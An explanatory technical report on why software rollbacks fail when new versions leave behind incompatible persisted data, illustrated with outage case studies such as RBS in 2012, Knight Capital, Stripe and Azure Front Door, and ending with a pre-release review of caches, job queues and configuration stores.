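# Why software rollbacks fail: schema migrations, persisted state and roll-forward fixes

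## What a rollback restores and what it leaves in place

A rollback puts the previous version of a program back into service, usually because the new version is faulty. It changes only the program, so any data the new version saved stays in place. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives an example of the problems this can cause. A team changes its program to compress data before saving it to disk. The new version saves some compressed data, and then the team rolls back. The old version cannot use this data because it has no code to decompress it.

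The compression and the old program can both work correctly on their own. The failure occurs when one version passes data to the other. This kind of change is called a protocol change. A protocol is the agreed form in which one piece of software passes data to another. AWS says protocol changes are the most common reason its teams have found for being unable to roll back, but it gives no count.

### How a new version goes into service

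A release is a new version of a program or its settings that operators put into service. Heroku, a platform that hosts applications, creates a numbered release for every code deployment and every change to a configuration variable or an attached service such as a database. A release can therefore change what a program does without changing its code.

Large services run many copies of the same program, and their operators usually replace the copies gradually rather than all at once. *Deployments*, a page in the manual for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing such copies, describes the usual procedure: start some new copies, remove some old ones when enough new ones are running, and repeat. By default, at least 75% of the intended number must be running throughout, and no more than 125% may exist, so a service with four copies has between three and five at any time. Users see no interruption,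 but the release creates a mixed-version period, in which old and new code run side by side on shared data. A gradual rollback creates a second one. In the compression example, the mixed-version period does harm before any rollback, because servers still on the old version fail on whatever the upgraded ones have saved to a common store.

A canary release sends a small share of traffic to the new version before sending the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases* works through a case in which the new version fails 20% of requests. If that version receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail. The deployment system can compare the canary's error rate with that of the other servers and roll back automatically if the gap is too wide. AWS's *Monitoring deployments for automatic rollback* describes the same feature in Amazon's configuration service, which returns a configuration to its previous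 version if an alarm goes off during deployment.

The 1% figure counts requests and doesn't limit the damage to data. Google points out that the canary and the other servers may share data stores, so a bad canary can harm the rest. Any server that reads the database may encounter a record the canary wrote in a new format. An error-rate alarm also doesn't test whether the old version can read what the canary has stored. AWS's *Implement change* says that automatic rollback returns a workload to its "previously-working operational state". This is true of the code, but it is true of the whole service only if the old version can work with the stored data.

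### Why the data stay behind

Persisted state is data that outlives the process that wrote it, such as database rows, files, cache entries, queued messages and stored configuration. A running program holds its data as objects joined by pointers, which are addresses that only make sense in that program's own memory. To save the data, the program must convert the objects into a self-contained sequence of bytes. This is called serialization, though *Encoding and Evolution*, a chapter of Martin Kleppmann's textbook on data systems, uses the term "encoding". The encoding rules are part of the code, so a team can change them within minutes by replacing a server program, but a row from five years ago keeps its original encoding until someone rewrites it.

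Many databases also have a schema, a declared structure of tables, columns and types. *Designing Data-Intensive Applications, 2nd Edition* (Kleppmann and Riccomini, 2026) notes that a relational database has exactly one schema in force at a time. A team changes it through a schema migration, which often converts the existing rows too. Rolling back the program does not reverse the migration. The Google Cloud article *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) gives an example: a team releases a new program, adds a column to the database, finds a fault in the program and has to roll it back. The old program may well cope with the extra column, but nobody has tested it against the new schema, so the team finds out during an incident.

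### Rollback, roll-forward fix and restore

In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish rolling back from two other remedies, roll-forward fixes and restores. A roll-forward fix corrects the fault in a newer release, which Hilton describes as the faulty release plus the smallest code change that removes the bug. A restore replaces current data with an earlier copy and loses anything written since that copy was made.

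For example, a service holds 10,000 text documents when version 2 replaces version 1 at noon. Version 2 compresses every document it saves and has an unrelated bug that crashes the search page. By one o'clock, users have created 200 documents and edited 100 old ones, so 300 of the 10,200 documents are now compressed.

| Action at one o'clock | Code then running | Data then stored | Result for users |
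|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Version 1 | All 10,200 documents, untouched | Search works; 300 documents will not open |
| Roll-forward fix | Version 3, which is version 2 with search repaired | All 10,200 documents, untouched | Everything works, once version 3 is ready |
| Restore of the noon copy | Version 2 | The 10,000 documents as they stood at noon | Search still crashes; an hour's work is gone |
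| Rollback and restore together | Version 1 | The 10,000 documents as they stood at noon | Search works; an hour's work is gone |

After the plain rollback, the 300 documents will not open, but they are still intact on the disk and a later version can read them. A restore erases them unless someone first copied the one o'clock data.

Hosting platforms document the same limit. Heroku's rollback command creates a new release from the old program image and the old configuration variables. It does not change state in attached services or elsewhere outside the application, and the customer must reconcile that state with the restored release. For example, the old variables may hold the address of a database that the team has since removed. A Kubernetes rollback restores only the template from which the system starts copies of the program.

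The term "rollback" is not used consistently. Heroku also uses it for a Postgres feature that creates a new database as the original stood at a chosen earlier time. This report treats that as the first step of a restore. If an application switches to the new database, all writes made since the chosen time remain only in the original.

### Who reads whose data

Code is backward compatible when it can read data that older code wrote, and forward compatible when it can read data that newer code wrote. A rollback needs forward compatibility, which is harder to arrange. As O'Reilly explains, programmers writing new code know the old format and can write code to handle it, but old code has to cope with additions that nobody had designed when it was written. In practice, old code must skip whatever it does not recognise. In 2012, the Royal Bank of Scotland could not simply back out of an upgrade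 to its batch software because the two versions were not compatible.

In its article, AWS instead calls a version "backwards compatible" when a team can roll it back without errors and without disrupting the functions that the previous version offered. A version can meet the textbook definition of backward compatibility but fail this one, as the compressing program would if it could still read uncompressed files. The term is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which meaning they intend.

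Tools may also check compatibility in only one direction. Confluent, which sells software built around the message system Kafka, provides a registry that compares each new schema with earlier ones before programs may use it. By default, the registry tests only backward compatibility. Confluent sensibly chose this default because a program that goes back to the start of a message log must be able to read the old messages in it. Confluent also finds forward compatibility harder to work with, since it requires one, in a sense, to anticipate all future changes. But a rollback depends on forward compatibility, which the default check does not test.

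### The condition for a safe rollback

Compatibility describes what two versions could do with each other's data. The safety of a rollback at a given moment depends also on what the new version has actually written by then. Let *S* be everything now stored, and let *R(v)* be everything that version *v* reads with the intended meaning. Rolling back to *v* is safe for data only if

*S* ⊆ *R(v)*

or in words, only if every stored item is one that *v* reads correctly.

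The condition normally holds at the moment of release, because everything in the store came from *v* or from versions whose data *v* could read. A release that begins by converting all existing rows can break it immediately. After that, each write by the new version may add an item to *S* that is outside *R(v)*. Suppose a service saves 20 records a second and the new version compresses only very large ones, about one in 10,000. A canary with 5% of the traffic saves one record a second. After a minute it has saved 60, with about a 0.6% chance that any are compressed, so a rollback would almost certainly do no harm. After an hour at full traffic, the new version has saved 72,000 records, including about seven compressed ones that *v* can't read, so the same rollback is no longer safe.

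*S* can also shrink, because cache entries expire and programs work through their queues, though database rows and files mostly stay. If only a few cache entries make a rollback unsafe, it may become safe again once they expire.

The condition can fail in three ways:

- The old code cannot parse the data. Version 1 opens a compressed document and finds no valid text in it.
- The old code parses the data but takes another meaning from it. New code stores the number 5,000,000,000 in 64 bits, old code keeps only the lower 32, and the result is 705,032,704.
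- Data that the old code needs has gone. The new version drops a field from each customer record, and the old version has no default value to put in its place.

The formula covers deletions only if each item of *S* is a whole record together with whatever it refers to. A customer record that has lost a required field then still counts as an item of *S*, and the old version cannot read it. If each field were a separate item, a deletion would shrink *S* and make the rollback look safer.

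A failure to parse produces errors that monitoring can catch. A truncated number is probably worse, because it looks like any other number and triggers no alert, so the old program may calculate with it and save the result. No version of the program can bring back deleted data, so the team has to restore it from a backup or some other copy.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. O'Reilly describes a case that meets it and still loses data. New code adds a field to a record. Old code reads the record, ignores the new field, updates something else and writes the record back without the field. The new data is lost even though every read was correct. Other faults involve no stored data. AWS gives a hypothetical example in which servers signal each other every five seconds to show that they are running, and a new release lengthens the interval to ten. While both versions are running,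 the old servers receive no signal from the new ones for more than five seconds and close their connections to them. This happens whether the team is deploying the release or rolling it back.

### The oldest safe version

The condition also determines how far back a team can go. The oldest safe version is the earliest release that meets it, and rolling back past that version is unsafe. Suppose version 4 of a program was the first that could decompress data and version 5 the first that compresses it. Until version 5 saves something, the team can return to version 1, if version 1 can read everything else in the store. After the first compressed save, which may come hours after the release, the oldest safe version is 4. Releasing the ability to read a format before the ability to write it is called two-phase deployment. AWS warns that even then, a team cannot undo both releases.

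A team may be unable to roll back several versions even if each version can read data written by the next. Confluent's ordinary forward check guarantees only that programs on the previous schema can read new data. For example, the first of three schemas might have a field with no default value, the second might add a default, and the third might remove the field. Programs on the second schema can read data from the third by filling in the default, and programs on the first can read data from the second because the field is still there, so both checks pass. But programs on the first schema cannot read data from the third, because the field is missing and they have no default for it. A stricter "transitive" setting, which compares each new schema with all its predecessors, would have caught this.

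Versions newer than the oldest safe one are not necessarily safe to roll back to. If developers removed the code for reading an old format from one of them while data in that format remained, that version can't read the data, although an earlier one can.

A platform's list of available releases doesn't show which of them can read the data saved by the current version. Heroku, for example, deletes a release's stored program only once it is more than 30 days old and no longer among the 20 most recent. A release from three weeks ago is therefore still available, whether or not it can read that data.

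## Outages in which rolling back failed or made matters worse

### RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank, June 2012

In June 2012, technicians at the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) group backed out a faulty software upgrade. Customers of RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank then went without accurate balances for days, and some for weeks. Two regulators investigated, so the public record is unusually detailed. The fullest account is the *Final Notice* (2014) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers.

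Banks generally update accounts in the evening. A program called a batch scheduler queues the day's withdrawals, deposits, payroll runs and other updates as "jobs" and makes sure they run in the right order. On Sunday 17 June, the group's central IT department upgraded the scheduler that NatWest and Ulster Bank shared, because it could no longer get enough support for the old software. It replaced Version 1 with Version 2A, which was Version 2 with a small patch.

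The first full batch ran on Monday evening. The mainframe used more of its capacity than normal, the system slowed down and several batches failed. Internal experts re-ran the failed batches by entering commands manually, and the complete batch finished that night. By Tuesday, Version 2A had been managing the banks' queues for two days. The FCA blames the patch for making Version 2A incompatible with Version 1, but doesn't say which data or settings the patch altered.

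On Tuesday 19 June, the team rolled back to Version 1. Many jobs then failed to appear in the queues, unprocessed jobs began to pile up, and incomplete batches went through to the two banks' systems. The team had tested going back to Version 1 from Version 2, which was compatible with it, but nobody had tested going back from Version 2A.

The FCA also found that the queues in the test system did not hold representative data. It said the IT department should have tested with the volumes and types of jobs that the banks handled in normal business. A rollback test on unrepresentative queues can pass because they contain nothing that the old version would misread.

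The group had missed an earlier chance to find the weakness. In August 2010, its internal auditors finished reviewing the mainframe's batch processes, including the procedures for backing out changes to the scheduler. They could not fully test the controls because they had too little documentation of the steps staff had taken in previous back-outs. The auditors left this problem out of their final report.

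Staff reloaded the missing jobs into the queues by hand. They had largely completed NatWest's batch for 19 June by the next morning, but not Ulster Bank's. By 21 June, Ulster Bank was more than a day behind, and each new day's batch started before the previous one had finished. Files and jobs from several days were then in the system together and interfered with one another. RBS and NatWest were stable by 25 June. Ulster Bank's scheduler did not work fully until 10 July, three weeks after the rollback.

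The incident affected at least 6.5 million customers in the UK, about a tenth of the population. Cash machines showed out-of-date balances, some customers abroad had their cards refused, and some companies could not pay their staff. The banks paid about £70.3 million in redress to UK customers and £460,000 to people and firms that were not customers. The FCA fined them £42 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, fined them another £14 million, according to the Bank of England's *PRA fines Royal Bank of Scotland, Natwest Bank and Ulster Bank* (2014). The redress and fines total about £127 million, excluding the banks' own recovery costs.

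With hindsight, the banks would probably have done better to keep Version 2A for a few more nights, since it had completed its batch, although with manual help. On the Tuesday, though, the team believed that it had a tested way to roll back. The FCA called the department's handling of the incident satisfactory and criticized the earlier testing and risk controls instead.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

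Six weeks later, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading. Most of the facts come from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's automated router filled a customer's order, called a parent order, by sending one or more smaller child orders to exchanges and other trading venues. The router still contained the code for Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. A yes-or-no field in the order, called a flag, had switched Power Peg on. In 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to open on 1 August. Knight reused the old flag, so that "yes"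 would now send an order through the new code, and intended to delete Power Peg.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The gradual release didn't expose the mistake, presumably because eligible orders only began to arrive when the programme opened.

Knight had changed the meaning of a field in its incoming orders. When orders arrived on 1 August with that field set to "yes", seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth still used the old meaning and started Power Peg.

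Power Peg originally stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. But in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted filled shares to an earlier point in the router's code, and it never retested Power Peg. The eighth server therefore sent child orders continuously, however many shares Knight had already bought or sold.

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt to stop the problem, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers still had Power Peg, so flagged orders now activated it there too, and the SEC found that this made the problem worse. If the router spread orders evenly over its servers, which the SEC doesn't say, Power Peg went from receiving one in eight new flagged orders to receiving all of them.

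The servers with the new code were working correctly, but staff understandably suspected that code because they had only just released it and the trouble began on the morning it was first used. Removing it could have helped only if Knight had also stopped the flagged orders or cleared the flag. The old program could still read the flag field but acted on its old meaning, so it ran Power Peg without a parsing error. Installing the new code on the eighth server would have been a better repair, and disconnecting the router would have been faster.

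Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes, though the SEC's order doesn't describe how. The SEC criticised the firm for having no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and in particular no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had also sent a group of employees 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30.

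By the end, 212 parent orders had led to about 4 million executed trades. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight was left with net purchases of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in others. Its loss came from these unwanted positions, and no change to its software could undo trades with other firms. Knight also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). The SEC does not divide the loss between the original mistake and the attempted rollback, so the cost of the rollback alone is unknown.

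### Stripe, July 2019

The payments company Stripe rolled back part of its database while its service was working normally, to prevent a repeat of an earlier outage, but the rollback caused another outage.

Stripe's database was divided into shards, each copied across several machines, or nodes. One node in each shard acted as the primary, and if it failed, the others elected a replacement. Stripe had been running a new minor version of the election protocol, which had a defect that appeared only when more than one node had stalled. On 10 July 2019, two nodes stalled but still passed health checks, according to Brigham Young University's incident database. The primary then failed, and the remaining nodes could not elect a new one. Stripe restarted every node in the cluster, and its service fully recovered at 17:02 UTC, 27 minutes after the trouble began.

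By 20:13, Stripe's engineers had found the part of the new election code that was probably responsible. At 20:42, they rolled all shards of the cluster back to the previous version, which took four minutes. *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity that quotes Stripe's report at length, calls the rollback "clearly the rational action to take". The cluster stayed healthy until 21:14, when automated alerts showed that some shards were unavailable again.

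The symptoms looked the same as before, but the cause was different. Stripe had recently changed the configuration of its production shards, and the old election code worked badly with the new settings, according to a summary of the report by Packt, a technology publisher. The affected machines ran short of processor time. Stripe restored service by updating the configuration and left the old code in place.

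Verhage (2019), in *Stripe Outage Smacked Businesses for Two Hours*, put the combined downtime at almost two hours, during which some businesses could not accept orders. The first outage lasted 27 minutes, so the second must have lasted up to an hour and a half. The precaution therefore probably did more damage that day than the original fault.

Stripe called the previous version a "known stable version", but its evidence of stability came from running that version with older settings. Configuration can change independently of the program, so a team rolling back to last month's code has to check what else has changed since then. Surfing Complexity's verdict on the decision is fair to engineers who feared another failure at any moment. But the service had been up for more than three and a half hours, and the defect needed an unusual combination of stalled nodes to appear. There may have been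 time to try the old version on one shard with the current settings and watch it for longer than half an hour.

### Azure Front Door, October 2025

One way to address Stripe's problem is to save a complete configuration that has worked and return to it. Azure Front Door is Microsoft's network of servers, in more than 210 locations, that carry traffic between internet users and its customers' websites. Microsoft had a system for saving and restoring its configuration, but on 29 October 2025 the saved copy was itself faulty.

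Azure Front Door has two parts. The control plane turns customers' settings into configuration data, and the data plane applies it on the servers that carry traffic. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that a configuration change goes first to a few test locations and then spreads in widening stages, each of which must pass a health check before the next begins. Once a change passes every check, the system saves the resulting configuration as a "last known good" snapshot for automated rollbacks. The whole process used to take five to ten minutes.

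On 29 October, a sequence of configuration changes across two versions of the control plane produced data that the servers in the data plane could not handle safely. The servers loaded the data and reported success, but crashed later when a background task that was clearing old configuration from memory hit a bug in the code that tracks which memory is still in use. By then, the change had passed every health check, spread around the world and updated the "last known good" snapshot, which held the last configuration to pass the checks. The checks had finished too early to catch the fault.

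Microsoft blocked all further configuration changes and began deploying a "last known good" configuration across its servers, according to a statement quoted in The Stack. A live status message preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft Azure* (2025) shows that engineers were also trying to keep the faulty configuration from starting up again during the rollback. Tiwari and colleagues do not explain how the engineers obtained a clean copy. They say Microsoft has since made it possible to return to any earlier snapshot with a single click, which suggests that this was harder at the time.

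Even with a clean copy, the service recovered slowly. On each server, a master process controlled the workers that handled customers' traffic, and when the master crashed, the workers went down too. To restart, the master had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations from scratch, which took about four and a half hours. Meanwhile, traffic shifted unevenly onto the remaining healthy servers, causing intermittent failures even in regions that were partly working.

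The outage lasted nearly eight and a half hours, from 15:41 to 00:05 UTC, according to Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a notice from one of Microsoft's customers. It disrupted Microsoft 365, Xbox Live, Microsoft's cloud management site and thousands of customers' websites, among other services (InfoQ, 2025). Microsoft kept its block on configuration changes until 5 November. Afterwards, changes took about 45 minutes to spread because Microsoft had added more stages, with longer bake periods between them.

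The repair most relevant to rollbacks is that servers now finish processing a new configuration before they report success. Tiwari and colleagues therefore expect a fault of this kind to appear within ten seconds at each stage. This makes the snapshot more reliable, at least for faults that appear during processing. A fault triggered only by a particular pattern of customer traffic could still appear after the snapshot is saved, so it seems sensible to keep several older snapshots as well and to measure how long one takes to load.

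Manual repairs can also defeat automated safeguards. On 9 October, three weeks before the larger outage, Microsoft's protection system correctly stopped another batch of incompatible data. Engineers then cleaned up the stuck data manually, which bypassed the protection. The data spread and reduced availability by about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google ended its large outage of 12 June 2025 without rolling back, as far as its incident report shows. The case is relevant here because the faulty code had been in service for two weeks before it failed, and the data that triggered the failure reached every region within seconds. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces the full report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

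Google's Service Control system checks whether each request that a program sends to Google's cloud services is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May, Google added a feature for further quota checks and released it region by region. The new code would crash if it met certain blank fields, but it ran only when a particular kind of policy was present. No such policy existed during the release, so every region appeared healthy. A canary release, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version first, would also have missed the fault because none of that traffic would have run the new code.

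At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database tables that Service Control reads. Google copies these tables around the world almost instantly, because customers' quotas apply globally. Service Control then crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They could act quickly because the developers had included a "red button", a switch to turn off that policy check. The switch was ready to go out about 25 minutes after the incident began and had reached every region within 40. Google does not say in the report whether it considered going back to the version from before 29 May, or whether that version would have coped with the blank fields. It might have, since it lacked the code that crashed. But replacing a program across every region takes longer than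 changing one setting, and would also have removed anything else Google had released in those two weeks.

The largest regions took longer to recover. When Service Control restarted there, its many copies all read from the same database table at once and overloaded it, as the program had no randomised delay to spread out the reads. In one US region, full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes, while engineers limited how many copies started at once and sent some traffic to other databases. A rollback would probably have caused the same overload, because it would have restarted the same copies.

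In its first, shorter report, Google said the main disruption lasted three hours and some products had after-effects for up to an hour, according to TheNote's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates* (2025). The outage also took down Google's status service, so customers waited about an hour for the first status report. Ventrata had trouble with online orders and payments.

The red button worked because it stopped the program from using the stored data, without changing either one. Google could then correct the policy without hurry. However, its developers had to build the button in advance, and Google acknowledged that a feature flag would have prevented the outage. With a flag, it could have turned on the new check one region at a time, starting with its own internal projects, and would have found the crash in testing.

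### Two rollbacks that worked

Unlike in most of these cases, rolling back worked after a failed upgrade at DFINITY, the foundation behind a blockchain network called the Internet Computer. *Post Mortem* (2024), on the foundation's forum, describes how a new version of the network's software replaced some error codes with others. When two groups of machines upgraded on 27 March 2024 and tried to restart, the new version did not recognise old codes in the history that the previous version had saved. Operators restored the previous version, and the machines resumed work. The previous version could read the history because it had written it, and the new version had probably saved little or nothing that could cause trouble, because it failed while starting up.

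Microsoft had more success with a rollback on the night of 30 September 2026. Many updates to its network gateways resumed at once and overwhelmed the service that supplies the gateways with their configuration. An earlier change had made the problem worse by slowing the processing of each request. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records that engineers tried pausing the updates, moving traffic and adding capacity, none of which fully solved the problem. They then rolled back the earlier change in one region, checked the result, and rolled it back in the others. The disruption ended an hour after the rollback began.

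Microsoft describes the change it rolled back as a performance change. If it affected only speed and not the format of the stored data, the old version would have been able to read that data after the rollback. Saved configurations also helped that night. Some gateways had lost their connections because they could not fetch new settings. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they loaded the last known good configuration from their own storage and reconnected.

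### What blocked the way back

These cases can show how rollbacks fail, but not how often. Most outages at most technology companies never lead to a public postmortem, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages (Real-World Engineering Challenges #10)* points out. Those that do tend to be large or embarrassing enough for customers or regulators to demand an explanation, while a rollback that fixes a small fault in five minutes is usually not reported publicly. Failure rates have to come from studies that count upgrade failures more systematically. Most published postmortems are also written by the operator, which may leave out details that reflect badly on it.

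| Outage | What blocked the way back | What ended the outage |
|---|---|---|
| RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank, 2012 | The old scheduler was incompatible with the patched version, and jobs went missing from the queues | Staff reloaded the jobs by hand |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Incoming orders carried a flag that meant something else to the old code | Knight stopped sending orders |
| Stripe, 2019 | The old election code worked badly with a newer configuration | Stripe updated the configuration |
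| Azure Front Door, 2025 | The saved "last known good" configuration contained the fault, and servers took hours to reload | Microsoft deployed a working configuration in stages |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | Google reported no attempt to roll back; faulty policy data had already reached every region | Google switched off the check that read the data |

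## Finding out before release what the new version will leave behind

RBS learned only after its rollback that the old scheduler was incompatible with the patched one. A team can usually find this out before a release, because by then it has both programs and can run one on the other's data. It helps to start even earlier, during design, because a format is easy to change before anyone has saved data in it. In an interview published by Kubernetes (2023), a contributor says developers designing a feature should consider how to enable and support it safely.

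### The review, step by step

1. List every store the new version writes to, including those it reaches through libraries and background jobs.
2. Take samples of what it writes to each store and have the version now in service read them. Check that the old version gets the right meaning, as well as looking for errors.
3. List everything the new version deletes, and check whether the old version needs it.
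4. For each item that fails, name the data step that a rollback would need, such as clearing a cache, converting rows or rebuilding an index. Write down who would do it, how long it would take and what it would lose.

The samples must come from the exact build being released, because even a small patch can make two versions incompatible, as it did at RBS.

Searching the code will find most of the writes in step 1, though probably not all. Shopify's *Caching Without Marshal Part Two* describes how developers at the e-commerce company searched for every call to their cache before replacing its format. The new format handled 95% of the entries immediately. To find the rest, the developers logged each object it could not encode and ran the two formats side by side for about six months. A team can get some of the same benefit in less time by running the new version through a day's normal work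 in a test environment, then checking what changed in each store.

Library upgrades need the same check, because they can change a format without anyone editing the code that saves the data. AWS avoids saving Java's built-in collection objects directly, since an update to Java may change their internal structure. It also stores a format version number with the data and often counts how many items its programs read and write in each format version. During an incident, a team could use these counts to check whether the new software had saved anything in the new format.

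The Kubernetes project asks developers whether users can disable a feature after enabling it. For a feature that encrypts stored data, one answer was yes, with a warning that users would lose data if they disabled it before moving the data to another encryption method. A revised answer lists the steps for turning the encryption off (Kubernetes), which is more useful because an operator under pressure can follow them.

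| Store | What a release may change | How the failure shows after a rollback | How to check beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database tables | Columns, constraints, the meaning of a value | Failed saves, wrong values | Run the old version on the new schema |
| Files and stored objects | Encoding, compression, fields | Some files will not open, or lose fields when the old code saves them | Open and save new files with the old version, then compare |
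| Shared caches | Entry format, class names, keys | Errors that come and go as entries expire; sometimes the program will not start | Fill a test cache with the new version, then start the old one |
| Message queues and delayed jobs | Job names, arguments | Jobs fail or never run, sometimes weeks later | Queue every type of job with the new version and run it with the old one |
| Configuration stores | New settings, reused flags, blank values | Crashes, or wrong behaviour without an error | Start the old version with the current configuration |
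| Search indexes and other derived data | The rules for building them | Missing or badly formatted results, with few errors | Run the same searches on both versions and compare |
| Users' devices | Local files, app versions, saved links | Errors for some users only | Connect the new app to the old servers |

Most teams remember the database and the files. The other five stores are easier to miss, partly because other teams often run them and partly because their contents seem temporary.

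### Shared caches

A cache keeps copies of data in fast storage so that a program doesn't have to fetch or calculate them again. Losing an entry is normally harmless because the program can recreate it, but an entry that is still there and can't be read can do more damage.

Shopify's *Caching Without Marshal Part 1* describes a code change that passed review and every automated test but caused failures during release. A developer had reorganised some of the program's classes, the templates from which it builds its objects. The cache stored the class names along with the data. During the release, servers running the new version saved entries with new class names, and servers still running the old version failed when they read those entries because they had no such classes. Shopify found nothing wrong with the new code itself. The tests missed the fault because they ran one version at a time,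 and it appeared only when two versions shared a cache.

GitLab, a software development platform that customers can run on their own machines, had a similar problem when customers went back from version 18.0 to 17.11. Its developers had changed the cache format to remove a warning about an outdated setting. The test instructions in *Update ActiveSupport cache_format_version to 7.1* called for checking that both the old and the new code could read login sessions. But other entries also used the new format, and version 17.11 could not read them and would not start. Clearing the cache would have solved the problem, but GitLab's maintenance tasks need the program to load first. According to GitLab's *Rails unable to initialize after downgrading from 18.0 to 17.11*, the only way to clear it was a separate script. A data step in a rollback therefore has to work even when the old program cannot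 start.

GitLab's *Fix incompatible Rails cache version from 7.1 to 6.1* makes the old version treat a new-format entry as a miss, as if the cache did not hold it. Shopify adopted the same rule for entries with unfamiliar class names. This works for a cache because the program can fetch or calculate the data again, but an unreadable row in a database may be the only copy. The upgrade guide for Ruby on Rails, the web framework both companies use, also advises a two-phase deployment for its new cache format.

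### What a cache change costs

Suppose a service handles 20,000 requests a second. It finds the data for 95% of them in its cache and sends the other 1,000 to the database. Cache entries expire after 24 hours. The team releases a new entry format at noon on Monday and rolls back at 3 p.m. The new version may have saved its last entry just before the rollback, so the old code can run into entries it can't read until 3 p.m. on Tuesday.

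If the old code treats those entries as misses, the rollback mainly adds work for the database. In three hours, about an eighth of the entries will expire and be rewritten in the new format. If requests are spread evenly over the entries, the rollback turns an eighth of the 19,000 hits a second into misses. Database load rises from 1,000 to about 3,400 queries a second, then falls as the old code replaces the entries.

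Another option is to put a format version in the cache key, the name under which the program saves an entry. The new version might use "v2:user:42" where the old one uses "user:42", so neither reads the other's entries. But the new version starts with an empty cache, so if every server switched at once, database load could jump from 1,000 to as much as 20,000 queries a second. The load would soon begin to fall, because after the first request for a popular item, later ones can use the cache.

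A gradual release reduces the jump in database load. A canary with 5% of the traffic handles 1,000 requests a second, all of which miss the cache at first. The remaining servers still send 950 a second to the database, so the total is 1,950. By the time those servers switch to the new version, the canary has already cached many of the popular items.

Rolling back can put more load on the database than the release did. During the first day, many of the old entries are still in the cache. After 24 hours they have all expired, so if the team then returns every server to the old version at once, the full 20,000 requests a second may reach the database.

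Old cache entries can also be out of date. If a customer changes her address, the new version updates the database and its own cache entry, but the old key, "user:42", still holds the previous address. The new version should therefore delete the old key whenever it changes the data. While both versions are running, the old servers can also leave the new key out of date, and they can delete it only if an earlier release added the code to do so.

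One way to protect the database is to warm the cache, which means loading popular items into it before users are sent there. Suppose the database can handle 5,000 queries a second and normally receives 1,000. A warming program that makes 2,000 queries a second could load 3.6 million items in half an hour and still leave room for a rise in traffic. The same program should be ready to warm the old version's keys before a late rollback.

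The team can also limit the number of requests it accepts. If the database can handle *C* queries a second and the hit rate is *h*, the service can accept about

*C* / (1 − *h*)

requests a second. With *C* at 5,000, it can accept 5,000 when the cache is empty, 10,000 at a hit rate of 50%, and the full 20,000 once the hit rate reaches 75%. Some users will have to wait or try again during this period, but the service keeps working for the rest and the cache keeps filling.

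The formula assumes that each miss causes one query, but a miss can cause more. *Slack's Incident on 2-22-22* (Nolan, 2022) describes an outage at the messaging company Slack during an upgrade that replaced working cache servers with empty ones. For one common request, a single missing entry triggered queries to every part of a divided database, so the load grew faster than the number of misses. Queries timed out, which prevented the cache from refilling. Engineers limited the requests that Slack's app makes when it starts, so that people already connected could keep working. They raised the limit too far, lowered it again, and then raised it in smaller steps. They also changed the query to fetch only the missing data.

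GitHub had a comparable failure on 3 March 2026. A bug in a new release made every user's entry in one cache expire, and the service had to recalculate and save them all. At the peak, about 40% of requests to its website failed, according to GitHub (2026). Rolling back the release ended the incident. GitHub has since added a switch to turn off the cache mechanism and is moving it to its own machine, where an overload should do less harm to other services.

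### Message queues and delayed jobs

A job queue holds work for a program to do later. GitLab's *Sidekiq Compatibility across Updates* explains that if a server running the new version queues a job with an extra argument and a server running the old version picks it up, the job fails because the old code expects fewer arguments. A rollback sends all the waiting jobs to the old code. If the new version introduced a type of job, the old version has no code to run it.

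Delayed jobs can make a rollback look successful when it wasn't. Suppose a new version runs for two hours and schedules 1,200 reminder emails, spread evenly over the next 30 days. Each job has an argument that the old version can't handle, so about 40 reminders fail every day after the rollback. This may be too few to set off an alarm, and the first failures may come after the team has closed the incident.

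Reviewers should therefore check how far ahead the program schedules work. GitLab's *Backwards compatibility across updates* warns that version 13.12 may run jobs queued by 13.0, because some customers skip the versions between them. It asks developers whether the previous release could run a job queued by the new one. Checking this for every changed job covers both the gradual release and the rollback. If the previous release couldn't run a job, the data step might convert the waiting jobs or hold them in a separate queue until a fixed version is ready. Deleting them is simpler, but then the work never gets done.

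### Configuration stores

Teams often keep settings in a database or a dedicated service so that they can change them without a release. A rollback may therefore leave the old version running with settings it has never used before, as happened at Stripe in 2019. A setting may also keep its format but change its meaning, as Knight's reused flag did.

The Kubernetes project may not change the format in which it stores an object until it has made a release that supports both the old format and the new one. This rule lets users upgrade and roll back without converting anything, unless they have deliberately used a feature that exists only in the new release. Using such a feature can make a rollback unsafe, but only for the users who chose it.

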